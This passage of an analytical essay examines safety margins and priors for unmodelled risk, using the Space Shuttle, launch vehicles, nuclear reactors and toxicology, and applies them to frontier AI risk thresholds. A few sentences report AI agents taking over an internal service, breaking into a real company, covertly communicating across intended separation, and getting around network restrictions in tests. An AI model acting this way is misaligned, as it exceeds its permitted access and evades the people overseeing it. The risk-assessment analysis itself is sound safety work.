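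The Shuttle also provides an example of a pathway that really was missing from the risk model but added little to the estimated risk once it was included. Orr, who worked on the flight software, reports that NASA added software errors to the model only after an analysis he had contributed to. For the first flight, the model put the risk from software errors at 1 in 600, or about 2% of the total.

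Hindsight could also have made the retrospective figures too high. NASA had one loss in the first 25 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number of losses would have been two or three, but there would still have been one or none about 27% of the time. A risk of 1 in 100 would have produced at least one loss about 22% of the time. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between those two figures, but it is strong evidence against 1 in 1,000, which would have produced a loss only about 2.5% of the time.

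Hamlin and colleagues note that their 2009 estimate, 1 in 85, agrees with the record of two losses in 129 flights. That agreement is weak evidence for the method, because they built the model after both accidents, when the causes were known.

### Rockets

Launch vehicles fail much more often than crewed spacecraft, so their record is less sensitive to luck. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights each failed (28%). The failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems was about 7%.

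Benjamin and colleagues then studied three families of rocket in more detail, and put the initial ratio of total to known risk at about 10 for Molniya/Soyuz, 3 for Atlas and 1 for Delta. The Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz, which are similar enough to count as one family, under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War. The United States developed Atlas under moderate pressure, and 10 of its first 19 flights failed. Delta's designers started with an existing rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

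It is hard to tell how much of this reflects unmodelled risk, because most of these programmes never had a PRA and so had no estimate to compare with their failures. Benjamin and colleagues appear to have extrapolated the slow decline in failures late in each programme back to the first flight, and treated all risk above that line as unknown or underestimated. But early rockets also fail for reasons their engineers understand, such as poor workmanship or a weak part that a rushed programme chose to fly anyway, and good analysts would have included those failures in their estimate. The ratios therefore describe how much a programme improved, and probably overstate what its analysts would have missed.

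In one older set of data that Benjamin and colleagues use, hydro-mechanical devices started with failure rates up to 12 times their mature level. In another, army equipment such as helicopters and radar started with rates up to 6 times the mature level. Benjamin and colleagues make a rough allowance for better technology by attributing a factor of two to it. They attribute the rest to unknown and underestimated risks, which leaves ratios of up to about six and three. They took the factor of two from the Shuttle, and nothing in the equipment data confirms it.

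The size of the improvement depends heavily on which mature failure rate is used. An initial rate of 28% is four times the mature rate of 7% in the launch data, which end in 1999. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, write that launch-vehicle failure rates have bottomed out at around 1 in 200, and 28% is 56 times that rate. But 1 in 200 describes the best rockets, whereas 7% is an average over good and bad ones, so the factor of 56 exaggerates what a typical programme learned.

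### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed probabilistic risk assessment to cover a full range of reactor accidents. The study estimated that a US commercial reactor would suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had operated for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years of reactor operation, or four times the predicted rate.

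Benjamin and colleagues argue that the whole excess of accidents over the prediction came from pathways the study left out. At Three Mile Island, in the United States, poor control-room instruments helped turn a fault into a core melt, and the analysts had left this factor out of their estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. Operators at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Only Fukushima, in Japan, came from a known type of risk. Counting it alone gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction.

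This result rests on only three accidents. If the true rate had equaled the study's prediction, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 12 times the prediction. The count is also open to dispute. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, but they say it involved three separate core melts. Since the prediction was per reactor-year, one could reasonably count five melts in total, which would raise the ratio from four to almost seven.

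Pooling reactors from around the world creates another problem, because the study estimated the risk for US plants and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design, so its accident is weak evidence about how well the American analysts had covered their own plants. It is better evidence about what happens when people apply one country's estimate to reactors in other countries.

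Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the ratio was higher at first. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both occurred in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. They conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate. But measuring over a period that ends just after an accident tends to overstate the rate. The remaining 11,000 reactor-years had one accident, a rate slightly less than twice the prediction. Reactors may well have become safer, since operators redesigned control rooms after Three Mile Island, but the difference between two accidents and one is too small to establish that.

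### Estimates that were too high

Some risk estimates in these fields were too high. At the start of the Apollo programme, analysts calculated the probability of a successful mission by combining deliberately pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem. Small exaggerations accumulate in such a calculation. Suppose a mission needs 100 parts to work and each has a true failure rate of 0.1%. The mission would succeed about 90% of the time, but analysts who assumed a failure rate of 1% for each part would calculate a success rate of about 37%.

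The Apollo risk estimates were so discouraging, and so clearly at odds with the facts, that NASA turned away from numerical risk assessment. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people at the agency were quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million a few years later, with little justification. The Apollo estimates were much too high, and they helped discredit a method that might have corrected this later optimism.

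Past failures can also make risk estimates too high once engineers have fixed their causes. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) describes an estimate for Centaur, an upper stage used on several rockets, that overstated the risk of its last launches by a factor of more than three. Leaving safeguards out of a model has the same effect on a smaller scale. In the 2009 Shuttle model, the ninth-largest risk was a cracked turbine wheel breaking up during re-entry. Hamlin and colleagues had not yet included the inspections meant to find such cracks, and expected this risk to drop off the list of largest risks once they did.

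### Which systems had the larger gaps?

Benjamin and colleagues combine their data with earlier research on accidents to identify factors that tend to widen the gap. These include new technology, scaling up a familiar design beyond its engineers' experience, and tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that a fault in one quickly spreads, as when leaking gas from Challenger's booster reached the fuel tank. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that operators of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled cannot follow the chain of events, and that accidents in such systems are to be expected.

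The other factors concern organisations. Managers may put cost and schedule ahead of safety, or discourage staff from reporting bad news. Several suppliers may build parts without enough oversight of how they fit together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team worked in metric units and another in imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues particularly emphasise pressure to meet optimistic schedules and budgets. They also suggest that whatever leads NASA to underestimate costs may lead it to underestimate safety risks, and list four space programmes whose costs grew to between 3 and 4.6 times the original estimate. Cost overruns are at best indirect evidence about safety, but they do suggest that people other than risk analysts were also optimistic.

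The rockets fit this account. Molniya/Soyuz was new and extremely rushed and had the largest ratio, while Delta used proven technology and had the smallest. But because newness and haste occurred together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The authors also knew how each programme had turned out when they described its circumstances. They base a table of recommended safety margins on these cases, so the table cannot be more precise than these few cases allow.

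Frontier AI appears to have most of the features on the list. The technology is new, developers scale it beyond their experience, and they compete to release it quickly. July's break-in at Hugging Face also involved unexpected coupling, when agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. If the historical pattern carries over, we should expect a ratio well above Delta's, though the evidence does not support a particular number.

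### How the gap shrank

Across the Shuttle and the three rocket families, Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk halved about every 40 flights during the early period. They attribute the similarity to a shared policy of changing the design or procedures to remove each new cause of failure.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than along this smooth curve. The risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main sources, whereas halving every 40 flights would have reduced it by about a third. The redesign after Challenger then cut the total risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, and more debris began to strike the spacecraft. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

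Experience therefore reduced the risk only when somebody learned from it and made a change. A run of successes could even increase the risk. Benjamin and colleagues cite Starbuck and Milliken's argument that 24 successful flights gave NASA the confidence to keep fine-tuning the Shuttle until it broke. Hamlin likewise found that the risk could rise when managers traded away safety margin for performance. Similarly, some of Centaur's failures resulted from changes meant to improve the stage or adapt it to new rockets.

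The most useful safety changes protected against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, crews began to inspect the heat shield in orbit and could repair it or wait for rescue. NASA introduced these measures because of foam strikes, but they also reduced the danger from micrometeoroids. Tests after the accident had shown that the wing panels were weaker than analysts had assumed. Without the new measures, this finding would have roughly doubled the estimated micrometeoroid risk. Unlike a fix for one known fault, broad measures like these can also reduce risks that nobody has identified yet.

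Frontier AI developers will find it harder to learn in this way. A failed launch is obvious, and engineers usually investigate it before the next one, but Anthropic did not notice for about three months that one of its models had broken into a real company. A rocket also keeps roughly the same design for dozens of flights, whereas developers replace their models within months. Some lessons should carry over from one model to the next, as they did from Thor to Delta, if developers fix general causes. In early July OpenAI repaired an internal service that its agents had taken over, but the worst of the Hugging Face break-in began within days. To avoid the catastrophes that risk thresholds are meant to prevent, developers would have to learn from near misses like these, because they cannot accept dozens of outright failures as rocket engineers did.

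## Can a safety margin make up for missing hazards?

NASA requires its programmes to hold reserves of money, time and mass because plans for all three tend to be optimistic. According to Benjamin and colleagues, safety policy for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons has not required a similar reserve for accident probability, so a system could pass with a calculated risk just under its limit. They point out that this amounts to assuming that unknown and underestimated risks are small compared with known ones, but the accident record suggests otherwise.

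A safety margin is a gap deliberately kept between the estimated risk and the threshold. In its annual report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called for a "healthy margin" for the Space Launch System, a new rocket, and its crew capsule, Orion, because the risk of the early flights could be much higher than calculated. Benjamin and colleagues suggested how large such margins should be. They took most of their material from a chapter in the second volume of the *NASA System Safety Handbook* (NASA, 2014).

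### How the multiplier works

Analysts first estimate the modelled risk, P_K. They then choose a margin ratio, which is the unmodelled or underestimated risk to allow for, divided by the modelled risk. They do this by finding past systems that engineers developed under similar conditions. Finally, they multiply the modelled risk by one plus the ratio and compare the result with the threshold:

adjusted risk = P_K × (1 + margin ratio)

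Designers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the threshold by one plus the ratio to find the highest modelled risk that will pass. This gives them a target before they build anything. The formula works only for small probabilities. With a ratio of 9, a modelled risk of 15% would become an impossible 150%.

Benjamin and colleagues give guideline ratios for systems about to enter service. In the table, a "novel design" uses new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, scales it beyond its engineers' experience, or has tightly coupled parts.

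| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | No novel design, at most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management | Delta |
| About 2 | Novel design, at least moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, management tending to be hierarchical | Atlas |
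| About 2 | Novel design and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, if the improvements made after Columbia had been in place |
| About 4 | Novel design, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, management tending to be hierarchical | Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | Novel design, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz |

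They consider a ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. They describe the figures as typical magnitudes rather than rules. That caution is justified because several rows are less reliable than they look.

The table gives Delta a ratio of 1, but their own analysis found that total risk was about equal to known risk from the start, which would give a ratio of 0. Rounding up is prudent, but the 1 is not a measurement. The Shuttle's ratio of 4 comes from the comparison just before the 25th flight, although the table is meant for systems that have not yet flown. Their figures for the first flight, 1 in 12 with hindsight and 1 in 42 without, give a ratio of only 2.5.

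One of the two rows for a ratio of 2 is based on a hypothetical Shuttle. In the 2014 version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues justified the same ratio with a different hypothetical Shuttle, whose managers had made safety their top priority. The other row differs from the row for 4 only in whether the time pressure is "at least moderate" or "significant", and a programme under significant time pressure fits both descriptions.

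Benjamin and colleagues also cite research on human error to support the ratio of 4. In CREAM, a method for estimating how often people make mistakes, a constant shortage of time multiplies the probability of an error by five. But that factor measures how much worse people perform under pressure. An analyst who knew about the pressure could include it in the model, so the factor is of little use for estimating how much analysts leave out.

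### What the margin does to the invented example

The developer in the invented example has a modelled risk of about 1% a year and a limit of 2%. The ratio it chooses decides whether the system passes:

| Margin ratio | Adjusted risk per year | Highest modelled risk that meets the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% |

At a ratio of 1 the system is exactly at the limit, and at any higher ratio it fails. In the example, the omitted pathway had a probability of 1.5% a year, so the right ratio was about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would have been slightly too small, and a ratio of 2 enough. But the developer does not know about the omitted pathway.

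A frontier AI developer would probably rule out the ratio of 1, since its technology is new and it works under competitive pressure. A ratio of 0 is also hard to defend. A popular AI system might complete 125 conversations within seconds, but most conversations come nowhere near the conditions that might lead to a catastrophe, whereas every rocket launch exposes the vehicle to nearly all the hazards of launching. One model's record would also carry over to the next only if the two counted as "equivalent".

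That leaves ratios of 2, 4 and anything up to 9, and the choice among them depends largely on how the company is run. If the analysts had found a modelled risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, a ratio of 2 would give an adjusted risk of 1.5% and the system would pass, but a ratio of 4 would give 2.5% and it would fail. For a developer under significant time pressure, the choice between those two ratios depends on whether safety comes ahead of schedule and whether managers listen to their staff. Few companies would admit that they put the schedule first, so it would be better for someone outside the company to choose the ratio before anyone has calculated the modelled risk. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin, so AI developers and regulators face this problem in practice.

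A larger ratio isn't always better. If the true ratio were 1, a developer that used a ratio of 9 would reject any system with a modelled risk above 0.2%, including many whose total risk would be far below the limit.

### Which estimates qualify for a margin?

In a note under the table's title, Benjamin and colleagues limit their ratios to cases where the modelled risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have both substantial operating experience and full-scope PRAs. The ratios do not apply to a limited PRA, or to any other method that "consciously neglects potentially important sources of risk". The 2014 version of the paper did not include this condition.

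In 1982, engineering judgement put the chance of losing a Shuttle crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. Applying the ratio of 4 multiplies this by five, which gives between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. Hamlin's retrospective figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, so the adjusted estimate would still have been at least 16 times too low. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 would have become 1 in 7, which is somewhat too high. The ratio was worked out for a detailed modern risk model with two hazards marked down, so it can't correct an estimate that is wrong for other reasons.

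SaferAI's cyber models do not meet this condition, because Murray and colleagues knowingly left out some kinds of attack and all harm other than economic damage. These exclusions were reasonable for a demonstration, but the ratios do not apply to estimates with deliberate omissions of this kind. The ratios also cannot be applied to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, because it gives no probability of a harmful cyberattack to multiply.

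A more thorough team would still struggle to meet the first half of the condition. It would need a similar AI system with a long operating record and a full-scope PRA, but frontier AI systems are too new to have long records. The team would also find it hard to show that its own assessment was full in scope because, as Jackson and colleagues noted, there is no objective test for this.

Multiplying a partial risk estimate by a safety margin can help show that a system fails a risk threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that the system passes. If the modelled pathways alone exceed the threshold after a modest margin, adding more pathways will not bring the total below it, provided that the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the ones they modelled. Before relying on a pass, the developer would have to estimate every pathway it knows it left out and apply the margin to the new total.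 The margin would then cover only pathways nobody has thought of and errors in the estimates.

Analysts also need to avoid correcting the same error twice. The ratios cover underestimated risks as well as unknown ones. If SaferAI's modellers raised their figures because simulated experts appear to give lower estimates than human ones, and then applied the full ratio, part of the margin would correct an error they had already fixed.

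### Why should missing risk grow with modelled risk?

Using a multiplier means assuming that a system with twice the modelled risk also has about twice the missing risk. This is not obvious, because an unknown hazard is not by definition related in size to the known ones.

Benjamin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that most changes engineers make after an accident are broad, like the in-orbit inspections of the Shuttle's heat shield. If most safety work is of this kind, it reduces known and unknown risks together, and the ratio between them stays roughly stable.

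Their data offer some further support. The Shuttle's known risk before its first flight was about 1 in 42 per flight, and the Reactor Safety Study put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. These figures differ by a factor of almost 500, but total risk was about three and a half times the known risk for the Shuttle and about four times for reactors. If the missing risk were a fixed amount, unrelated to the known risk, we would not expect such similar ratios. But this compares only two cases, measured in different units, and the reactor ratio rests on three accidents.

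The argument fails when safety work is narrow, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the developer in the invented example eliminates its 0.5% pathway with a filter that blocks one specific kind of request. The modelled risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, so at a ratio of 4 the adjusted risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. But the omitted pathway is still there, so the true total falls only from about 2.5% to about 2%. A developer under pressure to pass could exploit this by fixing only the pathways its analysts had modelled.

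By contrast, restricting what an AI system can do on a computer network would probably reduce the risk from many pathways at once, including some that nobody has listed. An assessor who uses a multiplier should therefore ask how the developer lowered its modelled risk. If the reduction came from a narrow fix, the assessor could leave the allowance for missing risk unchanged. In the example, that allowance was 4% (four times the original 1%). Adding it to the remaining 0.5% gives 4.5% instead of 2.5%.

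A more basic problem is that a ratio barely helps when analysts believe a hazard is close to impossible. If they put its risk at 0.001% a year, a ratio of 9 raises it only to about 0.01%. If they dismiss the hazard altogether, their estimate stays at zero whatever the ratio. No multiplier would have corrected Anthropic's assumption that its tests with fictional targets could not lead to a real break-in.

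A proportional margin on the total modelled risk protects against neglected hazards better than separate margins on each hazard, because the allowance from the larger modelled hazards can cover the neglected ones. But developers tend to assess cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control separately. If a developer sets a separate limit for loss of control and its analysts model that risk as almost zero, there will be almost no margin for the hazard they understand least. A fixed minimum allowance would avoid this, but the developer would need to justify it by something other than the modelled risk.

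### Dividing the safe dose when studies are missing

Toxicologists have used a similar correction since the 1980s and have been able to test it. To set a safe daily dose of a chemical, they usually start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If important studies are missing, regulators may divide again by a database uncertainty factor, typically 3 or 10, because those studies might have found harm at a lower dose.

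Suppose the animals in the available studies showed no harm at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives a safe dose of 0.3 milligrams. If nobody has studied the chemical's effects on reproduction, a further factor of 3 reduces this to 0.1. Now suppose a reproductive study would have found harm at any dose above 5 milligrams. The safe dose should then be 0.05, so a factor of 3 is too small, though 10 would have been enough.

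Regulators choose the factor in different ways. *A Method for Developing Rapid Screening Values for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients (APIs)*, which covers 119 drugs that may end up in water, uses a factor of 3 if an important study seems to be missing, most often one that follows reproduction over several generations, and 10 if there are no animal studies or only very limited ones. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has no default value and calls for experts to judge each case and give their reasons, as set out in its *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*.

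EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* shows such a judgement for one chemical, DBDPE. There were no long-term toxicity studies, but there were several other kinds, including studies of reproduction and development. The starting dose also came from mild effects that appeared at much lower doses than any other harm. EFSA therefore considered an additional factor of 3 sufficient, so people's exposure should be at least 300 times lower than the starting dose instead of 100 times.

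This differs from NASA's method because toxicologists know what a reasonably complete set of studies looks like and can see which ones are missing. They can also test the factor on chemicals that already have a complete set, by leaving out one study and checking how much the estimated safe dose changes. If the dose estimated without that study is too high by no more than the factor, the factor is large enough for that chemical.

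The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its factor on key studies of 69 pesticides. In 2005 four scientists at Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (TERA), a nonprofit, examined whether the factor also held for about 80 other chemicals that cause harm in different ways. They compared the highest harmless doses across five standard types of study. TERA's *Report of the Peer Consultation Meeting* (2005) describes how a panel of seven outside experts responded to the work.

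The report contains the main result only second-hand, in a comment by John Lipscomb, an EPA scientist speaking for himself. He said a slide showed that the default factors covered "over 80 or 90%" of the chemicals. He also noted that reproductive effects appeared at lower doses than long-term toxic effects in about 25–30% of cases. So a missing reproductive study would often matter, but the default factor would usually be large enough to make up for it.

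This is encouraging, but a factor that covers 80–90% of chemicals leaves 10–20% with a safe dose that is too high, before counting any extra margin in the other factors. Lipscomb warned that the chemicals might not be representative. Panel members added that the law requires a fixed list of studies for pesticides, but scientists often run studies on other chemicals because they already suspect a particular kind of harm, which could skew the results. The highest harmless dose also depends on which doses the experimenters tested.

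Most of the panel wanted to keep the database factor, including the default of 10, but did not think the analysis was enough to recommend specific values. Some would rather have the missing study done than see regulators apply a very large factor. Likewise, if an AI developer needs a large margin because nobody has run an important test, running the test is usually better.

AI developers could test a margin the way toxicologists do. If assessors ran the same ten kinds of test on many AI systems and calculated a risk for each system, they could then leave out one test at a time, recalculate the risks and see how much lower they became. This would give a margin for missing tests based on AI data instead of rocket launches. Developers would have to agree on a standard set of tests and express the results as numbers. The margin would also cover only known kinds of test, just as the toxicologists'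 factor cannot allow for a type of harm that none of the five standard studies would detect.

### Have these margins worked on new systems?

The database factor has passed a partial test of this kind. EPA developed it from data on pesticides, and TERA's scientists then tried it on other chemicals. But both groups compared animal studies with other animal studies, and did not check whether people exposed to the resulting "safe" doses were harmed.

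Benjamin and colleagues did not test their ratios on systems they had set aside for that purpose. For each number in their table, they cite as evidence the programme it came from. They note that ratios of 1 to 4 are consistent with the reliability records of commercial and military equipment, but they already had those records when they wrote the guidelines.

NASA's budgeting record suggests that margins do not necessarily improve even when their users can see the results. Benjamin and colleagues cite a Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysis of 34 NASA missions, which reported that cost reserves had become no more accurate over 20 years. Cost overruns are visible while a programme is still running, but a wrong accident probability can go unnoticed for decades.

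To test the safety ratios fairly, someone would have to choose a ratio for a new system in advance and then count the accidents. This would take far too long for rare catastrophes. If the invented system's true risk were 5% a year instead of the modelled 1%, it would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. At 1% a year the chance would be about 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of which figure was right. Developers could get an answer sooner by forecasting more frequent, less serious events, such as AI agents getting around network restrictions during tests, and recording how far the real rate exceeded the forecast. They would then have to argue that the ratio for minor incidents also holds for catastrophes, which is uncertain.

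## How can a probability for unknown causes be added?

A safety margin multiplies the modelled risk, so it adds almost nothing for a hazard that analysts consider close to impossible. The alternative is to give unknown causes their own probability. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) do this by adding a branch to the fault tree. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) instead allows for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. Both methods require judging how risky the system would seem to someone who did not rely on the risk model. For rockets, that judgement can draw on decades of launches, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

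### A branch in the fault tree

Everett and Dezfuli start with an ordinary fault tree and add one more event under its top OR gate, "unknown failure causes", with nothing beneath it. They can also add such an event lower in the tree, so that each subsystem has its own branch for unknown causes. Analysts calculate the other branches from the bottom up, using failure data for individual parts. The new branches have no parts, so analysts have to estimate their probabilities from the top down.

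Analysts therefore begin with a prior, which here is the belief about total risk that they hold before seeing the results of the model. For example, because the failure rates of rockets have never fallen much below 1 in 200 launches, Everett and Dezfuli think it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than about 1 in 500. The unknown causes must then account for the gap between the total risk and the modelled risk:

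P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

This is the earlier formula for total risk, rearranged. In their worked example, the modelled probability of failure is 0.1 and the believed total is 0.3, so P_U is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. P_U is slightly more than the 0.2 difference between the two probabilities because known and unknown causes overlap.

Everett and Dezfuli then replace the single values with distributions. The modelled risk has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the total has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. To derive a distribution for P_U, they must decide whether P_K and P_U are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the unknown scenarios are truly novel, the two are independent, so an error in P_K gives no information about P_U. If both depend on a general factor such as the quality of the organisation's safety programme, they will tend to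 be high together.

Everett and Dezfuli think either position can be defended, and they work through the case of full correlation, where the mathematics is simplest. To find the 90th percentile of P_U, for instance, they put the 90th percentiles of P_T and P_K into the formula. Repeating this for 10,000 random percentiles gives a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. They leave the independent case aside because the full distribution is hard to derive, but its mean and standard deviation are easy to calculate and come to about 0.22 and 0.10. Assuming independence instead of full correlation therefore barely changes the best estimate of the unknown risk, but makes it more uncertain. For frontier AI some correlation seems likely, because if tests underestimate what a system can do, both the modelled and the unmodelled risk would be higher than analysts think.

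### Does the answer merely return the prior?

With single values, adding P_U just returns the total risk the developer already believed in. Suppose the developer in the invented example, with its modelled risk of 1% a year, believes that the total risk is 3%. The formula gives a P_U of about 2%, and adding this to the modelled risk gives 3% again. If the developer had believed the total was 1.5%, P_U would be about 0.5% and the system would pass. The modelled pathways affect only how the total is divided between modelled and unknown causes, so the developer could have made the same decision without a risk model.

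The result is even odder if somebody later finds the omitted pathway and its probability is 1.5%. The modelled risk rises to about 2.5% and the unknown branch shrinks to about 0.5%, so the total is still 3%. Yet analysts would normally become more worried after discovering a pathway more probable than all their others combined.

Everett and Dezfuli avoid this problem with a Bayesian update, revising the prior in light of the modelled result. They assign completeness, the share of total risk that such an analysis finds, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For each possible total, they then estimate how likely an analysis of that quality would be to produce a modelled risk of 0.1. A total of 0.33 fits well because 30% of it is about 0.1, while a total of 0.12 fits badly because the analysts would have had to find more than 80% of the risk.

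In the slides for their talk, Everett and Dezfuli report an updated total with a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.08, which puts the unknown part at about 0.24. They also show that, for some risk limits, the fault tree alone suggests with very high confidence that the risk is acceptable, but the updated estimate suggests that it probably isn't.

In this example, the updated total (0.32) is close to the prior (0.30) because the prior already nearly agreed with the total implied by the analysis (0.33). The modelled result does affect the update, since repeating the calculation with a modelled risk of 0.03 instead of 0.1 gives a total of about 0.18, well below the prior. It may even have too much influence, because Everett and Dezfuli treat one analysis as 100 independent samples, which reduces its standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.005.

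The updated answer depends on two judgements, the prior and the completeness factor. According to the slides, a completeness of 0.3 is roughly consistent with the NASA handbook's guidelines for new systems developed under moderate to significant time pressure. The margin ratios of 2 and 4 come from the same guidelines and correspond to completeness of 33% and 20%. The update therefore relies on data from the same few rockets and Shuttle flights as the safety margin, and has the same weaknesses when applied to AI.

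### Where could a prior for frontier AI come from?

Everett and Dezfuli do not think the need for a prior is much of an obstacle. They argue that most engineered systems develop gradually from earlier ones, and that someone with no belief about total risk has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. The second claim is too strong, because the break-ins of July 2026 are good grounds for suspecting unknown causes even though they did not reveal the total risk.

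Incident records could inform a prior, but Jackson and colleagues report several problems with them. Developers tend to publicise successes more than failures, and many records omit what the AI system did. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when another source confirms it. Attacks carried out without AI, which are needed for comparison, are also becoming harder to find. Expert judgement can't simply replace the missing data, because experts need such data to calibrate their judgements.

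More experience may not help as much with AI as it did with rockets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* attributes much of the uncertainty to how AI models are made. Developers produce models by optimisation rather than assembling them from parts they understand, so they have no blueprint for predicting behaviour. Observing a model in the laboratory also gives limited assurance about what it will do elsewhere.

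Some writers conclude that nobody should put a number on the probability of unknown harms, which *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes as "unknown and unquantifiable". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes the opposing view, comparing warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and rough expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a fair point about decisions, but the comparison overstates the evidence available about AI. Challenger's engineers had seen problems with the seals on more than half of the earlier flights, whereas nobody has a series of near-catastrophes from which to judge a new AI model.

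Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting from a non-informative prior, which is meant to favour no particular answer, and updating it as evidence arrives. In a fault tree, such a prior can greatly overstate the probability of failure. A uniform prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its mean is 0.5. If ten independent causes each have a uniform prior and any one of them is enough for failure, the expected probability of failure is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) gives an example in which the true probability of failure was 0.171 but uniform priors implied 0.9995. After five observations of whether the system failed, the average estimate fell to 0.188, but the 95% interval was still 0.46 wide. After 100 observations, the interval's width fell to about 0.15. Nobody can observe 100 times whether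 an AI system causes a catastrophe, and failure-free tests are informative only about the conditions they cover.

The defenders' best reply is that analysts cannot avoid choosing a number, since leaving the branch out sets P_U to zero, which Everett and Dezfuli call "the most optimistic assumption possible". In the slides they add that nobody would accept an event tree whose outcome probabilities summed to less than one, so nobody should accept a fault tree whose causes fall short of the total risk. The analogy is imperfect because the outcomes of an event tree must logically sum to one, while no such rule fixes the total for a fault tree. The reply shows that zero is a poor choice, but it doesn't show what number would be a good one.

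A developer might still learn something from a range of priors. If every total that informed people would defend were above the 2% limit, the developer would know that its system should fail without having to choose among them. If the totals fall on both sides of the limit, the method shows only that the decision depends on the prior, and the developer cannot honestly describe a pass as a finding of its risk model.

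### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues approach the problem without a fault tree. They point out that a report on a possible catastrophe does not give the probability of the catastrophe. It gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

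Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The adjusted risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility.

In the invented example, suppose the annual risk is 1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it is not. With 90% confidence in the argument, the result is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, so the system just passes. With 80% confidence, the result is 2.8%, so the system fails. The table shows how the result changes with the risk assumed for an unsound argument.

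| Confidence in the argument | 3% a year if unsound | 10% a year if unsound | 30% a year if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% | 1.45% | 2.45% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

The risk if the argument is unsound is hard to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. It amounts to the risk we would assign if we could no longer trust the report, so we again need a prior for total risk. They respond by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. In their analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, they suppose for illustration that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the chance that the safety argument was flawed were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantial argument for a figure that low. In the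 invented example, a developer that accepts the 10% figure needs about 89% confidence in its argument.

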